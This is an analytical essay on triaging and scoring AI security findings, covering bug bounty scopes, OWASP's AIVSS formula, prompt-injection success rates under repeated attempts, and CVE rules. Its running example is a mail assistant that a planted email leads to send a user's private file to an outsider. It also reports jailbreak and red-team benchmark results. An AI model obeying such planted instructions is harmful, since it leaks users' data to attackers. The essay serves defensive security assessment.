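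Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate the AI programme, separate vulnerabilities from *abuse risks*. A vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk is a feature that can do unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google would often rather keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. The maker of the mail assistant could defend fetching web addresses in the same way. Under the 2025 programme, though, a single panel looks at the reward tables for both kinds of finding and pays the highest amount it can, so the finder has less reason to dispute the label.

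OpenAI keeps two programmes and moves reports between them. OpenAI (2026) opened the newer one in March for safety problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes it as covering both design and implementation flaws. The programme explicitly includes attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a victim's agent and leaks sensitive information, as happens with the mail assistant. But the attack has to work at least half the time, and this one works in 30% of trials. Although the harm to the victim is the same, a finding that could be Critical under Microsoft's table would therefore miss OpenAI's threshold.

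Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic's security programme covers infrastructure and code but excludes problems with a model's content and responses. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Whoever found the mail assistant attack would have to argue that the flaw lies in how the product handles files and web addresses, and Anthropic could reply that it lies in how the model responds to text.

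The policy settles one design dispute in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible and doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. It may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. By contrast, Microsoft's early 2026 programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot generally gave no award if the only fix was a change to the documentation.

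OpenAI's public safety programme and Anthropic's security programme both exclude jailbreaks, but both companies accept them elsewhere. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological ones. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of questions, if it gets detailed answers about biological threats. That is more than the $30,000 maximum on Microsoft's Copilot scale.

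### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues measured how common these positions were up to August 2025. They took their 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and found 168 documents about reporting flaws, some of which gave only a contact address. They split the passages about AI into 422 units and sorted these by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 units and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

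Forty-six vendors count as proactive because they say which AI reports they want or at least offer somewhere to send them. Another 115 don't mention AI. The remaining 103 count as restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind.

The acceptance rates for particular flaws are based on so few policies that a handful of vendors could shift any of them by changing their policies. The 71% for prompt injection comes from ten acceptances and four exclusions, and the 27% for jailbreaks from three acceptances and eight exclusions. For hallucinations, the paper gives both 17% and 14%, but its count of one acceptance in seven supports the lower figure.

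Vendors most consistently accept flaws that are described by the harm they do. When a policy named a breach of a security goal, such as one customer reading another's data, the flaw was in scope in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). Vendors were much less consistent about flaws named after a technique or an undesirable output. The finders of the mail assistant attack would therefore do better to title their report "outsider can read a user's private files" and mention "prompt injection" only in the description.

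Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two cited the lack of a direct fix. Google rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be impossible. The second reason is unrelated to severity, since a flaw that is hard to fix is no less harmful.

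Of 33 programmes that publish their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most, and four paid less. These rewards don't suggest that vendors generally consider AI flaws less important than others.

Piao and colleagues studied what vendors publish, which can differ from what vendors do. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it had fixed one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent. The study also predates the current Google and OpenAI programmes. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among the vendors that offered only an unpaid alternative channel for reports, but seven months later OpenAI began paying for some of those reports.

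## Raising the score for what an agent can do

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, starts from a CVSS version 4.0 base score and raises it according to the agent's autonomy, tools, memory and seven other characteristics.

OWASP compares two products that share a database flaw with a score of 8.0. One is a passive reporting tool, and the other is an agent that can read the database, interpret the data and email it to a competitor without anyone's approval. OWASP argues that the agent makes the flaw Critical, because agents can chain flaws together and turn text into actions on other systems. That is plausible in general, but the example is weak, because an attacker who gets the data out of the reporting tool can email it to the competitor too.

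Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, argues in *CVSS is Built for Code, Not AI Agents* that CVSS should be kept for what it does well and extended to cover agents. He announced the current version of AIVSS, 0.8, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) listed version 1.0 for 2026, but the security vendor Spektion still listed 0.8 in the middle of that year, and no later version seems to have appeared.

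### The ten factors

The rater gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some writing, tightly restricted | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language directly drives actions |
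| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | Fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs |
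| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change tools or control flow, or write and run code |

All ten count equally, so an agent gets as much for being hard to audit as for having control of a water plant's pumps.

### The formula

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

- B is the CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP doesn't allow version 3.1 scores here.
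- F is the sum of the ten factors.
- T is the threat multiplier: 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
- M is the mitigation factor: 1.0 for weak or no mitigation (the default), 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

The uplift is therefore a share of the gap between the base score and 10. OWASP sets T almost as high for a demonstration as for real attacks because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can reuse.

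OWASP's example of tool misuse is an agent that anyone can reach over the internet. An attacker types in malicious instructions, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect the company's internal systems. The base score is 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum of 10. Eight factors get 1 each, while persistence and self-modification get 0.5 each, so F is 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, which brings the final score to 9.9 after rounding.

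Version 0.5 instead averaged the base score with the factor sum, so a severe flaw in an agent with a low factor sum lost points. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used that version to rate 48 threats to a payment protocol for AI agents, and only eight reached High. In one of its calculations, a base score of 8.9 becomes 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. Version 0.8 would give the same inputs 9.3. A team that compares AIVSS scores from different reports needs to check the version first, because the change of formula alone moves this finding from Medium to Critical.

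### How much the flaw still matters

With T at 0.97 and no mitigation, the formula gives these scores:

| Base score | F = 2 | F = 5 | F = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

For a very capable agent, the severity of the flaw itself has little effect on the score. When F is 9, the most trivial flaw scores 8.7, which is High, and anything with a base score of 1.8 or more is Critical. The formula would also give 8.7 to a bug with no security impact, which CVSS scores at zero. A sensible team wouldn't score such a bug, but a leaked version number and a full takeover of the server can still end up in the same band or neighbouring ones.

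Mitigation has an outsized effect because M multiplies the whole sum, including the base score. The final score can therefore fall below the base score, even though OWASP calls the base score a "risk floor". With strong mitigation, no score can exceed 6.7, and the tool misuse example would drop to 6.6, well below its base score of 9.4. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out a Critical rating. For an agent with F at 9, every flaw is Medium with strong mitigation and High with partial mitigation.

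Raters will therefore argue about M, and OWASP's guidance on it is inconsistent. The definition of partial mitigation includes measures that nobody has validated against realistic attacks. Elsewhere, OWASP tells raters to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated measures. For the same untested filter, a vendor could cite the definition to claim 0.83, while an outside researcher could cite the default to claim 1.0.

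### Counting the same reach twice

CVSS 4.0 already rates damage to systems beyond the one with the flaw. OWASP tells raters to base that rating on everything the agent can reach through its tools, its delegated powers and other agents. Raters then score tools and multi-agent interaction again as factors.

This happens in the tool misuse example. The agent's connection to internal development tools justifies High ratings for damage to other systems. It is also why the agent scores 1 for tools and part of why it scores 1 for multi-agent interaction. Setting both factors to 0 would lower the final score only from 9.9 to 9.8, because the base score is close to the maximum. With a base score of 5.0, the two factors would add almost a full point.

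One could reply that the base score covers where the damage occurs, while the factors cover how readily an agent causes it. That distinction works for autonomy but less well for tools, because the tools factor is scored on how broad and powerful the agent's access is, which is mostly a measure of where damage can occur.

### Problems in the worked examples

OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main categories of agent risk. Three have Critical base scores, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. F is at least 6.5 in every example, and with F at 6.5, a base score of 1.8 is enough for a High rating.

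In the most striking example, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The score rises from a base of 2.1 to 7.1, and OWASP presents this as a case where the main source of risk is the agent rather than the flaw. But the 2.1 looks like a mistake. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but in CVSS this metric is about people other than the attacker. With User Interaction set to None, the base score is 6.3 and the final score is 8.6, so most of the severity comes from the flaw.

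The tool misuse example seems to have the same error. The attack as described involves only the attacker. With User Interaction set to None, the base score would be 10.0, the maximum, so an uplift could not raise it.

The factors are also open to dispute. OWASP gives the goal-shifting example a 1 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. The rubric reserves 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, so 0.5 fits better. With the base score left at 2.1, that change lowers the result to 6.7, which is Medium. In another example, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and several factors describe the criminal's agent instead of a product with a flaw. If OWASP applies its own rubric this loosely, raters at different companies are unlikely to agree.

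### OWASP's defence

OWASP says that AIVSS scores are *ordinal*, which means they rank findings, but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. It advises raters to go by severity band, treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, and never average scores across findings. It also says that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable to CVSS base scores, although both use the same severity bands. OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong mitigation as a provisional value set by consensus among the designers, and says it will adjust the value as organisations report data.

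This answers the complaint about false precision. It doesn't help with the crowding at the top, because that is a problem with the bands themselves: a team that follows the advice and ignores decimals will have a long list of Critical findings and no way to choose among them. The warning about averages also applies to F, which is a sum of ten ordinal ratings. (CVSS 3.1 does arithmetic on ordinal judgements too, but NIST at least compared its results with expert opinion.)

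OWASP argues that the uplift can greatly change the order of findings, and that teams should therefore follow the AIVSS ranking instead of the CVSS one. In its ten examples, only one pair changes places, and both of those findings end up Critical. Within a single product, the order may not change at all, because if a team gives every finding in an agent the same F, T and M, a higher base score always produces a higher AIVSS score, or the same one after rounding. AIVSS is more useful to a company that has flaws in many different agents and needs to know which agent to worry about.

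OWASP is working on a decision-tree method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), to use alongside the score. Its output would be an action instead of a number, which may work better when many findings fall in the same severity band.

### What a large uplift should prompt

When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises teams to focus on constraining the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or shortening its memory. It says patching the flaw alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk".

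This is true of the formula, but partly for a bad reason. Reducing the base score of the goal-shifting example from 2.1 to 1.0 lowers the final score only from 7.1 to 6.7, but a complete patch would leave no flaw to score. The advice makes more sense for prompt injection, where a patch may stop one wording of an attack and miss the next, while a restriction limits the damage from both.

There is also a limit to how much constraints can lower the score. The assistant in the example has no relevant tools to remove. Removing its remaining autonomy and all its memory would reduce F from 6.5 to 5.0 and the score from 7.1 to 5.9. Much of the rest comes from its use of natural language, its variability and its opacity, which a maker can't easily remove from a product built on a language model.

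### The mail assistant under AIVSS

If a rater counts the request for a summary as Passive interaction and the file as part of the assistant's own system, the mail assistant attack has a CVSS 4.0 base score of 7.1. Autonomy and language each get 1, because the assistant fetches addresses without approval and acts on text. Identity, multi-agent interaction and self-modification get 0. If the assistant keeps partial logs and remembers things only within a session, those two factors get 0.5 each. The other three factors are debatable, so F could reasonably be anything from 4.0 to 5.5. The final score is then between 8.2 and 8.6, and that whole range is rated High.

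If the assistant could also send money, Tools would rise to 1 and the score at the upper end would go from 8.6 to 8.8. AIVSS is supposed to capture this kind of added capability, but OWASP advises ignoring score differences of that size within a band.

The tools factor can also underrate the original attack. The assistant only reads files and fetches web addresses, so a rater could class its tools as read-only and score them at 0, even though the fetch sends the file to the outsider. The formula also leaves out the attack's 30% success rate. The closest factor is non-determinism, which raises the score when an agent's behaviour varies, even if that variation makes the attack fail.

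### Rival scores

Hossain and colleagues propose a Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) for the add-on skills they studied. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- instruction fidelity risk (IFR), or how easily text can redirect the skill
- data gravity (DG), the sensitivity of the data it handles
- action irreversibility (AI)
- blast radius (BR), or how far harm can spread
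- chain amplification (CA), or how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

SARS gives data sensitivity and irreversibility lower weights in an attempt to limit double counting, because both overlap with CVSS. The SARS score is also reported next to the CVSS score, not merged with it, so readers can see when a skill scores low on CVSS and high on SARS. In AIVSS, a reader who sees only the final 7.1 can't tell whether it comes from the flaw or the agent.

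The mail assistant attack would score about 4.8 if the rater treats fetching an address as read-only, and 6.5 if the rater treats it as sending a message, which nobody can undo. Both scores are Medium. I would be wary of comparing them with the AIVSS figures, since the scales share only their range.

On the project's public leaderboard, SARS had rated 48 of 1,299 evaluations High or Critical by 24 May 2026, compared with 164 for CVSS. Top scores are therefore harder to reach in SARS than in AIVSS, which can only raise a CVSS score unless the rater applies mitigation. SARS also separates malicious skills from harmless ones fairly well. The category averages published by Hossain and colleagues come to between 5.1 and 6.6 for malicious skills and 1.7 for harmless ones. SARS is much less useful for ranking malicious skills by severity, and its results depend heavily on the model doing the rating.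 Across four models, the average score on the labelled test set ranged from 1.74 to 5.57, and the detection rate from 35% to 95%.

Earlier evidence has a similar weakness. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used three language models to rate 56 attacks under CVSS and three other systems, then averaged and rounded the results. This tends to flatten differences between attacks, so a finding that the ratings vary too little may partly reflect the method. No published study seems to have tested whether human raters agree on AIVSS factors, or whether AIVSS scores predict harm better than CVSS scores do.

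Other schemes rate whole agents or jailbreaks. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 agents, which may help a buyer but doesn't rate a particular finding. Several new schemes score jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a technique from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is.

Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak scale when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in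 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

These scales could be used to rate the severity of harmful content, which Microsoft declined to do. They would help little with the mail assistant, because the outsider gains a stolen file but no new capability from the model.

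## Rating attacks that work only some of the time

The people who found the mail assistant attack sent the same email in 40 trials, and it worked in 12. A language model can respond differently to the same input because it writes one small piece of text at a time, and the software usually picks each piece at random, favouring those the model calculates are more likely. One early pick can determine whether the assistant summarises the outsider's email or follows its instructions. The rest of the inbox also changes from hour to hour, so the model rarely reads the email alongside the same messages twice.

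When an attack on a language model works only some of the time, there may be no hidden condition that explains why, so the triage team has to estimate how often it succeeds. Triage teams have traditionally assumed that a flaw either reproduces or doesn't. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, but an engineer can often find the condition that causes one, such as the timing of two processes, and then trigger the bug at will.

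### What an attack success rate measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of repeated trials in which an attack achieves its stated effect. The rate means little unless the tester fixes the success criterion, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts in each trial.

For the mail assistant, success means that the file's contents reach the outsider's server. If the assistant opened the file but never sent it in five of the failed trials, a tester who counted those as successes would report 17 of 40, or about 43%. Here the server's log shows whether the contents arrived, but often a person or another model has to judge whether an answer counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that attackers defeat half the time. A judge who is right about 80% of the answers from each system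 could still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, if the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly false alarms on the second.

The version and settings are easy to get wrong when testing a hosted product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on the model's safety tests, describes a coding test in which safety filters redirected about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that older model. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the test, also found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' extended reasoning because a default setting had changed.

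The number of attempts can change the result most. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 answers to each harmful request with its own method and kept the most promising one, but generated only one answer with the rival method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates can't show which method is better.

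Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. With 50 tries each and the randomness turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The rate was that high partly because some requests were not clearly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

A finding usually concerns one attack, so a triage team needs that attack's success rate. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes measuring it by running each attack many times, starting each run with no conversation history. An average over many attacks doesn't show the rate for any one of them, because an average of 30% could come from three attacks that always work and seven that never do.

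### What 12 successes in 40 trials show

Forty trials give only an estimate of the true rate. If 12 succeed, the estimate is 30%, and the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95% range of about 18% to 45%. Three successes in ten trials would also give an estimate of 30%, but the range would be about 11% to 60%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

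1 − (1 − p)^n

| Emails sent | True rate 18% | True rate 30% | True rate 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 66% | 83% |
| 10 | 86% | 97% | Over 99% |

The uncertainty about the rate therefore hardly matters when an outsider can send ten emails. It matters much more for a rule with a cut-off, such as the 50% requirement in OpenAI's safety programme. The mail assistant attack falls short of that even at the top of its range. But an attack with a true success rate of 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding in fewer than five of ten trials, so its finder could miss the cut-off through bad luck. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of trials.

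### How many trials a retest needs

Suppose the maker repairs the assistant, and the attack then fails in all 40 trials of a retest. The repair almost certainly had an effect, since an attack with a 30% success rate would fail 40 times in a row less than once in a million retests. Even nine failures in a row would be fairly good evidence of a change.

It takes many more trials to show that the new rate is low. If the attack fails in every trial, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

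| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | Chance that ten emails succeed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 53% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

After 40 trials with no successes, then, an outsider who sends ten emails could still have better than even odds of succeeding at least once. To show a rate below 1%, a team needs about 300 trials with no successes, or about 475 if it plans to allow one. A script can run these overnight, but it needs to check the outsider's server as well as the text of the summary.

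Even 3,000 clean trials would only cover the email that the team sent. If the repair is a filter that recognises that email's wording, the attack will fail every time until someone rewords the email. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was similarly cautious about a mail assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He took the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

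### When attempts are not independent

The 97% figure assumes that a failed email has no effect on the next one. In practice a failure may alert someone. The assistant might mention in its summary that a message contained strange instructions, and the user might report the sender. If each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker blocked for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

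p / (p + d × (1 − p))

If each failed email has a 20% chance of getting the outsider blocked, they have a 68% chance of eventually getting the file if they keep trying. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance is about 5%. Detection therefore protects much better against unreliable attacks than against fairly reliable ones.

Other effects favour the attacker. An outsider can study which emails failed and write better ones. They may not need to send another, because an email that stays in the inbox could work whenever the user asks for a summary. They can also send one email to each of a thousand users. At a 30% success rate, about 300 files would leak, and no recipient would see repeated attempts, although the maker might notice the pattern.

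Differences between targets also make repeated attempts less independent. If an attack works every time in some inboxes and never in others, sending it again to the same person doesn't improve its chance of success. The finders should therefore record whether they ran their 40 trials in one inbox or in several.

### What tests of repeated attempts have found

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was an early test of how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across planted instructions while doing a legitimate job. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI tried to make it carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing a user's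 largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

If every task had a 57% chance of success on every attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI also warned against relying on the average, because the tasks differ so much in the harm they do. Data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI still considered it a serious danger.

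Models have improved greatly since then. The card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions, one of which drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 participants, by CAISI's count. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Against other companies' models, the chance with 15 attempts was at least 9.2% and mostly between 24% and 53%.

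These figures for Fable 5.1 come from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so small differences between models at this level mean little. The rate also depends on the benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

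Anthropic has since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

The table below compares published results with the predictions of the formula for independent attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are from Schneier. The tests differ, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

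| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | 1% |

Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but usually less than the formula predicts, probably because attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios and the hard ones remain. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards succeeded, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had the same chance of success regardless of scenario, the successes would have been spread across about 26 scenarios.

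With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios succeeded. Dividing three by 1,100 gives a highest plausible success rate of about 0.3%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to divide by 110, which gives nearly 3%. Anthropic's testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, so the result may be weak evidence about an attacker who targets Fable 5.1.

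### How much depends on the attacker

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. One version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, and a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93% against the same model and scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test because Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

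Other testers have found large effects too. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The 30% for the mail assistant is therefore the rate for one email written by one team, and a more skilled attacker could do much better.

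Shade's results also show that a safeguard can look more effective per attempt than per target. In attacks on Fable 5.1, a filter that checks incoming material for planted instructions cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38. A maker who quoted only the per-attempt rates would lead customers to overestimate how much the filter protects them from a persistent attacker.

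Companies don't all publish the same measure. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, on attacks the company already knew about. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that success rates from OpenAI's test environments are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

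### Whether a low rate should lower the severity

The argument for lowering the score is that unreliability is a form of attack complexity. CVSS 3.1 rates Attack Complexity as High when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the attacker can't control which words the model generates. CVSS 4.0 provides a precedent, because its Attack Requirements metric lowers the score for a race condition that an attacker may need several attempts to exploit.

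The choice has a large effect on the mail assistant's version 3.1 scores:

| | Complexity Low | Complexity High |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction Required, Scope Unchanged | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Interaction Required, Scope Changed | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Interaction None, Scope Unchanged | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Interaction None, Scope Changed | 8.6 | 6.8 |

If complexity is rated High, all four scores are Medium. A company that sends only High and Critical findings to its engineers would then never fix the flaw, however it rated interaction and scope.

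The argument against choosing High is that the outsider can make up for the unreliability by trying again. Sending another email takes almost no effort, and a failed one may leave no trace. FIRST defines complexity as Low when an attacker can expect repeatable success, and a 97% chance of success within ten emails comes close to that. The metric also has only two values, so a rater who chooses High for an attack that works 30% of the time has to give the same value to one that works once in a thousand attempts.

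The second argument is stronger for the mail assistant, and Low is the better choice. The argument is weaker when each attempt takes substantial resources or is easy to notice. At a rate of 0.1%, an outsider would need about 690 emails for a 50% chance of getting one particular person's file, and somebody would probably notice. High complexity would be reasonable in that case. The outsider could instead email 10,000 users once each and expect about ten files, but the number of customers exposed is a matter of risk, which the CVSS score leaves out.

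Rating tables mostly don't account for how often an attack works. Microsoft's sets an accuracy condition only for inference attacks, and AIVSS leaves out the success rate. OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least 50% of the time determines whether a report qualifies, not how severe the finding is. The company doesn't explain the figure, but it may be meant to save staff time, since an engineer who tries such an attack five times has a chance of about 97% or higher of seeing it work at least once.

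A cut-off based on single attempts still excludes attacks that would succeed easily in practice. A team that needs a cut-off could instead estimate how many attempts an attacker can make before anyone is likely to notice, and base it on the chance that at least one of them succeeds. If the outsider can send ten emails unnoticed, the mail assistant attack would easily pass a 50% cut-off.

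## What makes a finding a vulnerability

An attack can work every time and do serious harm without exploiting a vulnerability. For example, a thief with a stolen administrator password can delete every file on a server whose software has no flaw. A triage team therefore can't tell from a severity score whether an attack exploits a vulnerability.

The definition in the CVE Program's rules for CNAs offers a test. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. It defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, it adds a second description, "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy. Together these make three premises:

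- **Policy:** the product has a security policy, explicit or implicit, and the finding breaks it.
- **Exploitation:** someone can use the weakness to break the policy.
- **Impact:** confidentiality, integrity or availability suffers.

The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a finding must satisfy both descriptions. Rule 4.1.2 supports a loose reading, because its examples of security impact include more access for an attacker, less availability, and any other violation of security policy. If violating a policy is itself an impact, most disputes are about what the policy was.

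That is certainly true of the mail assistant. Exploitation and impact are clear, and the maker and the finders disagree only about the policy.

The CVE Program uses "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for matters of discretion. Most of its rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can both follow them and reach different answers about the same finding.

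### Who decides what the policy was

The maker largely writes its own security policy, through its documentation, its settings and what it promises customers. Under rule 4.1.1, if a maker determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. No matching rule covers a maker that finds no vulnerability. This difference is sensible because makers have little reason to invent flaws in their own products and an obvious reason to deny them. If the maker says there is no vulnerability, the finder can take that decision to a Root if the flaw is public, or start a dispute if it isn't.

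An issue can get a CVE record even if the vendor doesn't consider it a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe an example from around the start of the year, without naming the parties. A vendor that was also a CNA didn't regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE, the non-profit that acts as one of the programme's top-level Roots, and MITRE put the two CNAs in touch. The second CNA eventually published the record itself.

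The Board also discussed the 72-hour limit for assigning an identifier. The limit is meant to run from when someone determines that a vulnerability exists, not from when the report arrives. A vendor that is still deciding therefore hasn't missed the deadline, which may frustrate researchers waiting for an answer.

A CNA can publish a record with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, and the record may keep the tag permanently. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to show both sides and let users judge. Showing both sides would serve the mail assistant's customers fairly well, because they would learn about the leak and could turn off web access while the dispute continued.

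### The same harm with and without a promise

PyTorch, a framework for building and running AI models, can load model files containing code that runs during loading. Someone who opens a malicious file this way may give an attacker control of their computer. PyTorch's *Security Policy* doesn't count this as a vulnerability. It compares running an untrusted model to running untrusted code, and warns users never to load an untrusted file this way. The policy takes the same position on PyTorch's tools for spreading work across several computers. Anyone on the network can use these tools to run code, but they are meant only for internal communication.

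PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode, "weights_only", that is supposed to keep code in the file from running. A researcher showed that a malicious file could run code in this mode too. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 (Critical). The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0.

An attacker achieves the same thing in both modes, but PyTorch had told users that the restricted mode was safe. The finder relied on this in the advisory, OSV's *PyTorch*, pointing out that people choose the restricted mode because they know the other one is dangerous.

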